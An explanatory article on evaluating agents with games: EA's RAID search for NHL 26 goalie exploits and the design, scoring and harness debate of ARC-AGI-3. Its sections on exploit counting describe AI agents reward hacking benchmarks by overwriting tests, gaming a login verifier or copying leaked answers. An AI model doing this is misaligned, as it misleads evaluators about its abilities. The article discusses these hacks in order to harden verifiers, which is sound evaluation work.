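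Some public leaderboards now take opponents into account in this way. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes contests in Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is lying. Its leaderboard lists an "Equilibrium Rating" for each model.

However, the table has to be small enough to fill in. Ten agents make 45 pairs, which at 2,500 games per pair requires 112,500 games. Games with more players are even harder, because the table needs a cell for every group that could play together. Lanctot and colleagues had records of about 31,000 seven-player games of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, played by nearly 53,000 people. Those players could form far too many groups of seven to fill in a table, so the researchers applied voting rules to the recorded results. Some of these rules predicted players' finishing order better than Elo did.

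Evaluators also need to read the game records, because a win may come from an opponent's illegal moves or a crash. If that happens often, the table mostly measures which agents follow the rules.

### Single-agent tasks with a faulty verifier

Most agent benchmarks have no opponent. A bug in a login system doesn't change because other models have learned to fix it, so the player choosing tasks is only a way to set weights. This is useful if a benchmark contains many nearly identical tasks. Otherwise, evaluators can usually learn more by publishing the result for each task and explaining the weights they chose. They could still calculate the equilibrium as a check, and if nearly all the weight falls on two or three tasks, a person should inspect those first.

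An evaluator can't use any of these methods to check whether a score is deserved. Suppose another model is added to A, B and C, overwrites the tests and scores 100 on every task. It would have the best plain average, win every vote and take all the weight among the models, just as D did among the strategies. In a game, D's wins would be real, and the designer could weaken D. The evaluator would have to repair the verifier and run the models again, because the table doesn't show what the new model could score without overwriting the tests.

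## How Electronic Arts trained agents to find exploits in NHL 26

A payoff table can only compare strategies that somebody has already found. Since the early 2000s, Electronic Arts (EA), which publishes the FIFA, Battlefield and NHL games, has worked on programs that find new strategies by playing. In NHL 26, an ice hockey game, EA trained agents to look for ways to score too easily against the computer-controlled goalie.

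### Early searches for easy goals

The early experiments used FIFA 99, a football game. Researchers called a manoeuvre that scores repeatedly with unreasonable ease a "sweet spot". *Semi-Automated Gameplay Analysis by Machine Learning* (Southey, Xiao and colleagues, 2005) describes how a program searched for sweet spots by taking corner kicks aimed at random points and recording how often a teammate scored. A learning program turned the results into simple rules about where the ball should land, then tested the rules with more kicks near the edges of the promising areas. In one large area near a goalpost, the chance of a goal was above 40% because a nearby defender ran away from the ball. EA's Vancouver studio then used the tool while developing later FIFA games.

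In *Evolutionary behavior testing of commercial computer games*, Chan, Denzinger and colleagues searched for whole sequences of moves from the kickoff. Their program bred new sequences from those that had come closest to scoring, and reported only those that scored in at least 80 of 100 repeat runs. About 100 sequences met this threshold. In one, a winger kicks the ball towards the goal line, and a defender slows down, apparently expecting it to go out. The winger then reaches the ball and passes to a free teammate, who scores. This was a fault because the defender made the same mistake nearly every time. Many of the other sequences looked like acceptable football to the designers, so a person still had to decide which ones were faults.

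### From scripted bots to learning agents

Studios have mostly automated their testing with scripted bots, which follow human-written instructions. EA's bots are called AutoPlayers. A tester gives them objectives such as "move", "defend" or "attack", and existing code works out the details. *Technical Challenges of Deploying Reinforcement Learning Agents for Game Testing* (Gillberg, Bergdahl et al., 2023) explains that EA needed them because Battlefield V had 601 features to test, which would have taken people about half a million hours, or 300 years of work.

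Scripted bots usually find their way with a navigation mesh, a map of the routes designers expect characters to take, so they tend to miss faults that lie off those routes. In *Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021, first presented in 2020), Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues let characters walk through one wall in a small test level. A scripted bot walked around it. They also trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, in this case for getting closer to a series of targets. These agents learned to walk through the wall because it was the shortest way.

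In a second level, Bergdahl and colleagues marked where the learning agents were standing when their time ran out. The marks showed all five places where a player could get stuck. With four machines running the game, the agents took about 30,000 actions a second, roughly as many as 3,000 people would.

However, the agents explored less as they improved. Early in training they spread out over the whole map, but by the end they kept to a nearly ideal route, so they would have missed a fault elsewhere.

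### Exploring, imitating and playing to win

Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, dealt with this by paying agents only for going where few had been before. They trained 320 agents on a map 500 metres square with walls to climb, lifts and difficult jumps. The program recorded a new point whenever an agent was more than 5 metres from every earlier point. Otherwise it added one visit to the nearest point and paid the agent:

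reward = 0.5 × (1 − visits/500)

An agent's reward for visiting a place fell from about 0.5 when the place was new to 0.25 after 250 visits and zero after 500. The agents covered about 90% of the map in 24 hours, while agents that moved at random reached only the parts that were easy to get to. They also found faults that nobody had planted. In one place, agents got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky. In another, they climbed a sloping corner where the designers had meant players to take a lift.

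Other testing agents imitate people. In *Automated Video Game Testing Using Synthetic and Human-Like Agents*, Ariyurek, Betin-Can and Surer (2019) planted 45 bugs in three small games and recorded 427 attempts by 15 people to find them. They then trained agents to pursue the goals each person seemed to have, such as trying to walk through walls. No single person found every bug, but together they found all the bugs in one game and 90% in each of the others, because they tried different things. The agents that imitated them reproduced some of this variety.

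EA has also combined the approaches by training agents to explore near routes an expert has demonstrated, so that they focus on places that matter to players.

EA was looking for ways to score on the goalie, so it needed agents that play to win. Agents that explore everywhere are good at finding holes in a map, but they could visit every part of the ice without learning how to score from any of it. Agents that imitate people are good at finding problems players are likely to run into, but if they copied ordinary players, they would mostly repeat ordinary shots. However, Luo and colleagues point out that agents that play to win may keep following one safe route without trying anything else.

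### Obstacles in real games

Most of this research used purpose-built levels, but in 2023 Gillberg and colleagues reported on EA's use of learning agents in two commercial games, Battlefield 2042 and Dead Space. The agents flew helicopters, whose handling kept changing during development, and moved in zero gravity. These tasks were hard to script, and EA used scripted bots for everything else.

Training agents takes a lot of gameplay, and full games generate it slowly. EA could run 250 helicopters at once on five servers in Battlefield because it is a multiplayer game, but only seven agents in Dead Space, a single-player game. Speeding up Battlefield made parked helicopters fall through the ground. The team also built simplified practice areas and advised others to train on a stable copy of the game, since keeping up with daily changes was "virtually impossible". Even then, a change to the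 game would almost certainly require retraining the agent.

Gillberg and colleagues also found that most game developers lacked the expertise to write good reward functions, the rules for scoring an agent's behavior. A tool for playtesters would need a reward function they could understand and adjust themselves.

AI agents that play through the screen need less preparation but still struggle with fast games. On 20 games described by Luo and colleagues, such agents had a success rate of 68–76% when allowed ten tries, compared with 92% for people. The agents failed mostly on timing and small buttons.

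### How RAID works

Human playtesters spent hours looking for ways to beat the NHL 26 goalie, and they had to look again whenever the goalie or the game changed. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant et al., 2026) describes RAID, the method EA developed to reduce this work.

One attacker faces the goalie with no other players on the ice. The agent receives the position, speed and direction of the puck, net and goalie as numbers, along with its own last eight actions. It earns a reward for each goal, and further rewards for bringing the puck closer to the goal and for taking shots that the game itself rates as promising. The search then proceeds as follows:

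1. Train an agent until its scoring chance reaches 90% or it has gone 50,000 steps without improving.
2. Let it play until it has scored 100 goals. Record its most common shot type and the average position of the puck when it shot.
3. Add this strategy to a list, unless the agent scored less than 10% of the time.
4. Start a new agent from scratch. Pay it nothing for a strategy that uses the same shot type as one on the list and shoots from within 2 metres of the recorded position.
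5. Repeat for as many rounds as time allows.

Suppose the first agent learns a backhand shot from a certain spot. The second agent earns nothing for a backhand taken 1.5 metres from that spot, but it gets the full reward for a backhand taken 2.5 metres from it or for a wrist shot from the same spot.

RAID borrows from a field called quality diversity. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such methods keep a set of good but different solutions instead of improving a single best one. Some of them train several agents at once while also learning what should count as different, so each agent's goal keeps changing as it trains. In RAID, the list stays the same while an agent trains. RAID takes longer because it trains agents one after another, but its rule for what counts as different is easy to understand. If the strategies look too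 similar, a playtester can raise the distance in that rule from 2 metres to 4.

A playtester can also add strategies to the list before the search begins, such as shots the designers want to work or exploits the studio knows about but hasn't fixed yet.

### Keeping the agent within human limits

Hockey game designers have little interest in a goal that only a machine could score. Southey and colleagues had made the same point about FIFA, noting that even if kicking the ball at one exact pixel always led to a goal, no human player could do it reliably enough for it to matter.

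Fuchs and colleagues therefore gave the agent some of the controls that people use: two controller sticks for skating and handling the hockey stick, and five buttons for "dekes", feints that draw the goalie out of position. The agent could choose an action only once every five frames, or 12 times a second if the game runs at 60 frames a second. The program also smoothed the controller stick movements by averaging each new command with earlier ones, using a factor of 0.2. If that is the weight of the newest command, as is usual, a sudden change of direction is 20% complete after one update and 67% complete after five (1 − 0.8⁵).

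These limits slow the agent's actions but don't make its observations less precise. It still receives the goalie's exact position, so some of its goals may be harder for a person to repeat than they look.

### What the agents found

For comparison, Fuchs and colleagues first trained 20 agents in the ordinary way, each with a different random start and a reward for every goal. Nine learned only a snapshot from the left side of the goal, and the other eleven learned only a backhand from the right.

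Twenty runs can't rule out other strategies. A strategy that turns up in 5% of runs would have a 36% chance of not appearing in any of the twenty (0.95²⁰). But a team using ordinary training would have to fix or exclude both known strategies before it was likely to see a third.

Fuchs and colleagues then ran RAID twice. In each case, the first ten rounds produced ten strategies, including both of those from ordinary training. One search stopped there, after 14 hours. The other continued to 30 rounds and took 48 hours on a single PC. Its returns fell steadily:

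| Rounds | Strategies above the 10% cut-off | Rounds that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 0 |
| 11–19 | 6 | 3 |
| 20–30 | 3 | 8 |

If every round took equally long, the first ten strategies took about an hour and a half each to find, and the last three took nearly six hours each. A failed round doesn't prove that no strategies were left to find, because the agent may have got stuck. RAID therefore leaves failed strategies off the list, so a later agent with a different random start can try them again.

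The rule compared only the ends of the agents' attacks, but it also changed the routes they took to the shot. In rounds 12 and 13, the agents shot from almost the same place, but they skated there from opposite sides, and one used a backhand while the other used a snapshot.

EA's researchers first used RAID on an outdated version of the game. When they showed the results to the game's developers, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had already found and that were still unfixed in that version. This is good evidence that RAID can find faults that matter to a studio. Fuchs and colleagues don't report how many exploits the testers had found in total, so we can't tell what share of the faults RAID finds. They also compared RAID only with ordinary training, so another method of encouraging variety might have done as well.

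### Goals without a shot

Some agents scored without shooting, which surprised the researchers. The program recorded a strategy only when an agent took a shot, so these goals counted but the strategy didn't go on the list, and later agents could still earn rewards for it. The researchers changed the program to record the puck's last position before the goal when there is no shot.

The researchers were looking for unexpected behaviour but still wrongly assumed that every goal begins with a shot. A log for an exploit search should start from the result, here a goal, and record what led to it. If the program can't describe a success, it should save the run for a person to review.

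### What still needs a person

RAID finds strategies that score often, but it can't distinguish exploits from strategies the designers intended. A well-placed shot that beats the goalie may be what a skilled player should attempt. EA's playtesters therefore had to watch the results and decide which strategies were exploits, as FIFA's designers had done two decades earlier.

A second search can't confirm that a repair has worked, because it may by chance miss an exploit that still works. The two RAID searches found mostly similar strategies, but each found one in its eighth round that the other missed. Rerunning the old agent isn't reliable either. Even a slight change in the goalie's behaviour can confuse an agent that learned to play against the earlier version, so playtesters have to try the old exploit themselves.

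Fixed tests can do part of this job. The goalkeeper in EA's football game FC 26 is itself a trained agent, and EA tests it on more than 300 set scenarios, according to Frostbite, the company's game-engine team. Evaluators of AI agents can check a repair more easily when the exploit lies entirely in the work the agent submits, because they can run the repaired verifier on a saved copy of that work.

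Averaging causes another problem when an agent shoots from more than one position. In the eighth round of the shorter search, the agent had learned to shoot from two positions, depending on where it started. RAID recorded the average of the two, and about a third of the shots fell outside the 2-metre circle around that point, so later agents could still earn rewards for those shots.

In a worse case, the rule might exclude nothing. Suppose an agent takes half its shots from one spot and half from another 5 metres away. The average position is 2.5 metres from both, so the next agent could learn the same behaviour and still receive the full reward. Fuchs and colleagues suggest grouping the shots into clusters, which would let the program list each habit separately.

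### Rewarding new exploits in evaluations

An evaluation team that has one strong agent attack a benchmark repeatedly may get the same result as EA's 20 ordinary runs. Suppose the agent gets full marks in all 20 attempts by overwriting the tests instead of doing the task. The hack rate is 100%, but the team has found only one exploit. After the team protects the tests, the next 20 attempts may reveal another. Teams should therefore publish the number of different exploits they found as well as the hack rate.

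Researchers have seen similar narrowing in language models trained to write harmful prompts for testing other models' safeguards. In *Active Attacks* (2025), attackers trained with earlier methods settled on prompts from a single category of harm, even when the method rewarded novelty. The paper's own method reached 6 of 11 categories. Improving the defences during training may not be enough to keep attacks varied. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that doing so delayed the narrowing, but that by the 24th round attackers had narrowed to a similar degree whether or not the defences were updated.

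RAID gives an agent no reward for repeating an exploit, whereas a novelty bonus still lets it earn some. This may be why RAID worked well in hockey, though nobody appears to have compared the two approaches on the same game. An evaluation team that can't retrain a model could keep a list of known exploits, show it to the attacking agent and give no credit for using them again. The scoring program has to enforce the no-credit rule, since the agent may ignore an instruction to try something new.

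Two of EA's settings need adjusting for evaluations, starting with the limit on the agent's controls. EA set this limit because its customers are human, but an agent looking for exploits in a benchmark should be as well equipped as the agents the benchmark will test.

The second is the 10% cut-off. A hockey player gains little from a shot that works 5% of the time. But if an AI agent can check its result and try again before submitting, an exploit with the same success rate has about a 40% chance of working at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Evaluators should keep rare exploits on their list if agents can retry.

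### When are two text exploits the same?

In hockey, shot type and distance are a convenient way to judge whether two exploits are similar. Fuchs and colleagues don't say how to judge this for agents that act by writing text. In Anthropic's login task, one agent could pass by making the site refuse everyone, and another by locking every account. Their code would look different, but both would exploit the same gap, because no test tries a correct password. A third agent that changed the tests would exploit a different gap.

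Comparing the text itself takes the least work. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes two common ways to do this for harmful prompts. One counts the short runs of words that two prompts share. The other uses a model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measures how far apart the lists are. The paper warns that prompts can be far apart by the second measure without differing in style or in the kind of harm they seek. An agent rewarded for distance could therefore keep rewriting the same exploit. In the login task, both measures might count the first two agents' work as separate discoveries.

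RAID compares final states, and an evaluator could do the same with the files or database an agent leaves behind. This comparison ignores differences in wording, but it would still wrongly separate a site that refuses everyone from one with locked accounts. It can also group different leaks together. If one agent copies a correct answer from a file it shouldn't have been able to read and another takes the same answer from the internet, the two leaks produce the same final state.

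A third option is to sort exploits by the kind of flaw they use, such as a leaked answer or an unprotected test. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) uses a list of such flaws to guide its search. These categories are easy to understand, as EA's shot types are, but somebody has to think of each one first. *BenchShield* (2026) found 419 separate exploits in 314 agent runs and left 43% unclassified. Some of the unclassified exploits shared a pattern missing from its list, in which the verifier opened the agent's work in a way that let the agent run code during scoring.

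A search that uses categories therefore needs an "other" group, and it should keep rewarding exploits in that group after the first, so that agents aren't discouraged from finding more that the evaluators hadn't foreseen. It should also label each exploit rather than each run. In *BenchShield*, 80 of the 314 runs contained more than one independent exploit, so a single label per run would have hidden some of them, much as RAID's average hid the hockey agent's second position.

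For someone maintaining a benchmark, it is probably most useful to count two exploits as the same if one repair stops both. Adding a test that the correct password still works would stop both the agent that refuses everyone and the agent that locks every account, but not the agent that changes the tests. This fits the definition in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), which treats an exploit as the mechanism that gets past the verifier. The repaired verifier must still accept correct solutions, because one that rejected everything would stop every exploit and make them all look the same.

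This definition is too slow to apply after every attempt, because somebody has to write the repair first. An evaluation team could sort exploits into categories during the search, then use repairs to check the categories afterwards. If a repair stops one exploit but not another in the same category, the category is too broad, and the search may have failed to reward a new discovery. If one repair stops exploits in several categories, the search has rewarded the same flaw more than once.

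## ARC-AGI-3, an AI benchmark built by a game studio

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that publishes AI benchmarks, set up a small game studio to make games that test agents, and paid members of the public to play them first. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It has 135 short games, which people and agents play without instructions.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes one game, ls20. The player moves around a map and has to discover that a certain object changes the shape of a symbol, and that the exit opens only when the shape is right. The second level adds pellets that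 restore used-up moves, and in the third the symbol's colour matters too.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a technical report, treats intelligence as efficiency. An agent beats the benchmark if it learns and wins games it has never seen, using no more actions than people need. Only actions that affect the game count, so an agent can think for any length of time.

### How the studio worked

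The studio had a lead developer who ran the production process, several developers who made games, and an engineer who built shared tools. Each game passed through four stages:

1. **Specification.** The developer describes the game, and the team reviews the idea before anyone builds it.
2. **Internal test.** The developer makes a prototype and tries it on colleagues.
3. **External test.** Members of the public play the game.
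4. **Done.** The team assigns the game to the public or private part of the benchmark.

The team first expected each developer to finish one game before starting the next, but developers got more done with three or four games at different stages. The team also gave up Unity, a commercial game engine, because it was too slow to work with, and wrote an engine that could run 1,000 frames a second. At one frame per move, a program can make a million moves in about 17 minutes, which makes heavy automated testing practical.

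Developers could not use words, numbers, recognisable objects or conventions such as green for "go". Players should need only basic ideas, such as symmetry, gravity and the difference between inside and outside. Even a game's title might contain a clue, so the public sees only a four-character code.

Each game also had to differ from the others. The team considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This test helps keep out near-copies, which can reverse a ranking, as in Balduzzi and colleagues' example.

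ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. Its previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, had about ten public puzzles for every private one, a ratio that had become risky, according to the technical report. Both earlier ARC benchmarks use grids in which numbers stand for colours. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think named the right colours for the numbers, although the prompt hadn't explained the code. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had seen plenty of ARC data in training. A developer could also generate millions of similar puzzles to train a model on. ARC Prize therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 harder than the public ones, and most of them work differently.

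### The preview in August 2025

Seven months before the launch, ARC Prize held a 30-day competition with three public games and three private ones. It tested eight entries on the private games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists these results:

| Agent | Method | Levels completed | Actions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Learned search | 18 | 255,964 | 12.58% |
| Blind Squirrel | Rule-based search | 13 | 109,108 | 6.71% |
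| Explore It Till You Solve It | Search using a graph of screens | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| GuidedRandomAgent | Rule-based search | 11 | 39,881 | 2.24% |
| Fluxonian | Language model that writes code | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play and a language model | 5 | 7,226 | 4.37% |
| Tomas Engine | Language model | 1 | 79 | 3.70% |

The competition ranked agents by levels completed. The top four all used what ARC Prize calls "smart random" search. The winner learned to predict which actions would change the screen. In one game, it made nearly 350 clicks with no effect before it learned what was clickable.

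Rudakov and colleagues built the third-placed agent, which doesn't learn. It divides the screen into objects, records every state it has seen, and heads for the nearest action it hasn't tried. This works because the same action in the same state always has the same result. In later eight-hour runs, after they fixed a bug, the agent solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six games. They also compared Fluxonian, which used GPT-4.1, with an agent that chose every action at random. With about 4,000 actions per game, the random agent completed six private levels and Fluxonian completed five.

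ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to beat by brute force. This is a serious fault in a reasoning benchmark, and it took much less work to find with six games than it would have with 135. Magic players also found Nadu's main combination during a preview, but Wizards had already printed the card.

The preview scores also had a weakness. Tomas Engine completed one level but scored slightly more than an agent that completed twelve. Across three games of nine levels each, completing one level at full efficiency would earn 1/27 of the maximum score, or 3.7%, however easy the level was. ARC Prize later gave early levels less weight.

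### Random play and the graph of states

The studio's automated checks begin with a program that chooses actions at random for up to 50,000 steps. If the program beats a level, the game fails the check. In a second run of up to a million steps, it must not beat any level after the tutorial. A third run of the same length checks for crashes and other errors. The tools also replay recordings of known wins and losses to check that the same moves still lead to the same result, a kind of automatic retest that could have helped Skullclamp's developers.

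A million steps of random play can miss levels that are too easy to win by luck. Under ARC Prize's limit, random play should win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. If a try lasts 100 steps, a million steps make 10,000 tries. A level that random play wins once in 3,300 tries, about three times the limit, would still have about a 5% chance of going unbeaten.

The studio therefore also draws a graph of the game. Each point is a state of the game, and each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. When two sequences of actions reach the same state, the program merges them so it doesn't explore that state twice. If it can map a whole level, it can calculate the exact chance that random play will win.

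Many levels are too big for that, but a partial graph can still put bounds on the chance that random play wins. Suppose random play reaches a known win with a probability of 0.002% and leaves the mapped part of the level with a probability of 0.005%. The chance of a win is then between 0.002%, if every unmapped path loses, and 0.007%, if every unmapped path wins. The whole range is below the limit of 0.01%, so the level passes.

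On a level exactly at the limit, an agent making 1,000 independent tries has about a 10% chance of at least one win (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). The first level of ls20, which dates from the preview, is far above the limit: random play wins it once in 355 tries, so 1,000 tries give about a 94% chance of at least one win. ARC Prize accepts this on tutorial levels, which show players how the game works.

Random play is also a very weak test. Suppose a level requires three correct clicks in order, and each target covers 16 of the 4,096 cells. Three random clicks succeed about once in 17 million tries, so the level passes easily. But if the screen shows ten objects, an agent that clicks objects at random succeeds about once in 1,000 tries. In Rudakov and colleagues' tests, a purely random agent completed three levels across the public preview games. When they made it choose among objects instead of single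 cells, it completed five levels of one game and two of another.

Evaluators who use this kind of check should therefore run both random play and the best low-compute search they can find. The winning entries from a preview competition are good candidates, since their builders have already done the work of developing a search.

### What the human testers did

ARC Prize held playtesting sessions for ARC-AGI-3 in San Francisco three days a week, so developers got feedback within days. For ARC-AGI-2, it had tested people in large groups, two or three months apart. According to the ARC-AGI-3 technical report, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Testers got through about nine games in a 90-minute session. They saw each game only once, and staff asked them to finish a game after 20 minutes.

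About ten people tried each game that reached the benchmark, and ARC Prize considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them, working independently, completed every level. Other games went back to their developers, who looked for the level where most people dropped out and then watched replays to see what had confused them. A sharp drop in players at one level can point to an unclear rule or a sudden jump in difficulty. In one public game, cd82, some players never got past the second level, but most who did went on to finish, which suggests that the game is hard at the start and fairly easy afterwards.

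Passing the two-solver rule is good evidence that a game can be solved, but much weaker evidence that it is easy. A game that only one person in ten could solve would still have a 26% chance of being solved by at least two of ten testers.

Testers received $115 to $140 for a session, plus $5 for each game they solved. This pay scheme led a few to rush through the games, abandoning hard ones to look for easier ones. ARC Prize decided that these testers had misread the pay rule and excluded their sessions.

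Testers may have understood the payment scheme correctly. A hard game paid the same $5 as an easy one, so skipping hard games was a sensible way to earn more in 90 minutes. It was also an exploit, because ARC Prize was paying for serious attempts. A bonus that grew with each level would have given testers a reason to keep going, and the benchmark's own scoring rule works similarly.

### The scoring rule

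Let h be the number of actions in the human baseline for a level, and a the number the agent used. The level score is:

min(1.15, h/a)²

An agent that completes a level in as many actions as the baseline scores 100% on that level. An agent that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that doesn't complete the level scores zero.

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, where level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. It can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the unweighted average of all game scores.

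| Rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Squaring the ratio | Winning by trying everything. An agent that uses ten times as many actions as the baseline gets 1% instead of 10%. |
| Weighting later levels | Luck on the tutorial. In a game with six levels, the first is worth 1/21 of the score and the last 6/21. |
| Limiting the ratio to 1.15 | A shortcut on one level that lifts the score for the whole game. |
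| Limiting the game score | Very fast play on early levels that makes up for failing later ones. |

Suppose a game has six levels with a baseline of 20 actions each. An agent completes the first three in 20, 25 and 40 actions, finds a shortcut that wins the fourth in 2, and gets no further. Its level scores are 100%, 64%, 25% and 132%, so its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 1.32)/21, or about 40%. Without the 1.15 limit, the fourth level would score 10,000%, and the game score would reach its own limit of 10/21, or 48%. If the agent had completed the fourth level without the shortcut, in 20 actions, its game score would have been 33%.

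The shortcut therefore still raises the score, though much less than it might have. The technical report gives 115% as the highest possible level score, but its formula squares the ratio after capping it, which allows 132%.

To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions on a level as a human. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since a win that slow would earn less than 4% for the level. However, the levels come in a fixed order, so an agent stopped on the second can't play the rest, including any it might have played well.

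A replay from May 2026, described in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, shows why early levels deserve little weight. Claude Opus 4.7 beat the first level of a game in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter there, but the second level required the real rule, and Opus never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game, and would have scored about 8% if all seven levels had counted equally.

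### A baseline that changed after launch

In April 2026, weeks after the launch, ARC Prize redefined the human baseline, which had been the number of actions the second-best player took on each level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that on at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to judge could rule out the shortest solution. Anyone who chose wrong lost points through bad luck when compared with the second-best player.

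The baseline is now the median player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle players if the number is even. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, because one weak level could keep a person's total below 100% even if they were well ahead of the baseline on almost all the others. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

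Critics can still object that the baseline leaves out everyone who failed. ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, show that players completed every level in 145 of 342 plays (42%). In two of these games, only two people finished. The baseline for a late level may therefore come from a few of the most successful testers.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is true in the sense that at least two people completed each one, but a reader could easily take it to mean that an ordinary person scores 100% and that a model scoring 50% is far below human level.

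The 48% may also understate what people can do. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, well short of the time limit, so many testers seem to have given up with only a $5 bonus at stake. A fairer report would give the average tester's score next to the model's and keep 100% as the score of an efficient player who finishes everything.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, the best score by a leading model was 0.5%. The scores below are for games that ARC Prize keeps private. It gave each model a short prompt and no tools. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter uses the model developer's features to keep the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long.

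| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the later ones come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which lists one score per model without naming the harness. The page lists the adapter score for the other recent models, so the 97.7% is presumably an adapter score too.

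With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after models could finish the games. Instead, it found that the strongest models tend either to fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as people.

Small models also improved once they could write code. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first mid-year competition prize to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python. The final winner scored 72.56%, according to Faisal. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, using an open model on a single graphics processor with no internet access. The agent kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. A year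 earlier, the leading method was a clever form of random search.

### Which number measures the model?

Switching from the standard harness to the adapter raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points, from 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting to 99.9%. The reasoning setting mattered much less with the adapter, and the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 on the standard harness.

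OpenAI had raised the issue in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The company found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with summaries, as it does in its own products. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

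ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it gives every model the same conditions and makes each decide for itself what to remember. It argues that a truly general AI should be able to handle this. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that the 99.9% score was achieved by an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model.

ARC Prize also had an earlier reason to distrust harnesses. Before launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the other games. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. A harness can evidently contain a lot of its designers' knowledge about particular games.

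The adapter is different because its features weren't made for ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet replied to OpenAI that he rejected harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear. ARC Prize has reported both scores on its leaderboard since September.

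The adapter score is better evidence than the standard score of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The human testers could remember what they were thinking a moment earlier, and the adapter gives a model something similar. It doesn't provide a code interpreter or a scratch pad, which the testers didn't have either. The standard score also measures how well a model can write notes to replace its lost reasoning. That skill matters to anyone whose software discards a model's reasoning, but a low standard score doesn't show that the model can't work out the rules.

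The standard harness makes results easier to audit because a model's notes are visible, whereas ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's adapter carries forward. Reviewers had to read Opus's reasoning to discover that it had won with a false theory.

Using adapters also changes the ranking. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it by about two with adapters. Gemini 4 Argon loses 48 points without its adapter, while Fable 5.2 loses about 16, so running every model on the same harness doesn't handicap them equally.

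Comparing scores from different conditions is more misleading than reporting either score alone. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cited the 99.9% as proof that the model "saturates" the benchmark. TNW admits that its coverage compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Under the same conditions, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The claim that Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2% mixed different games as well as different harnesses, since Sol had played the easier public games and Opus 5 the private ones.

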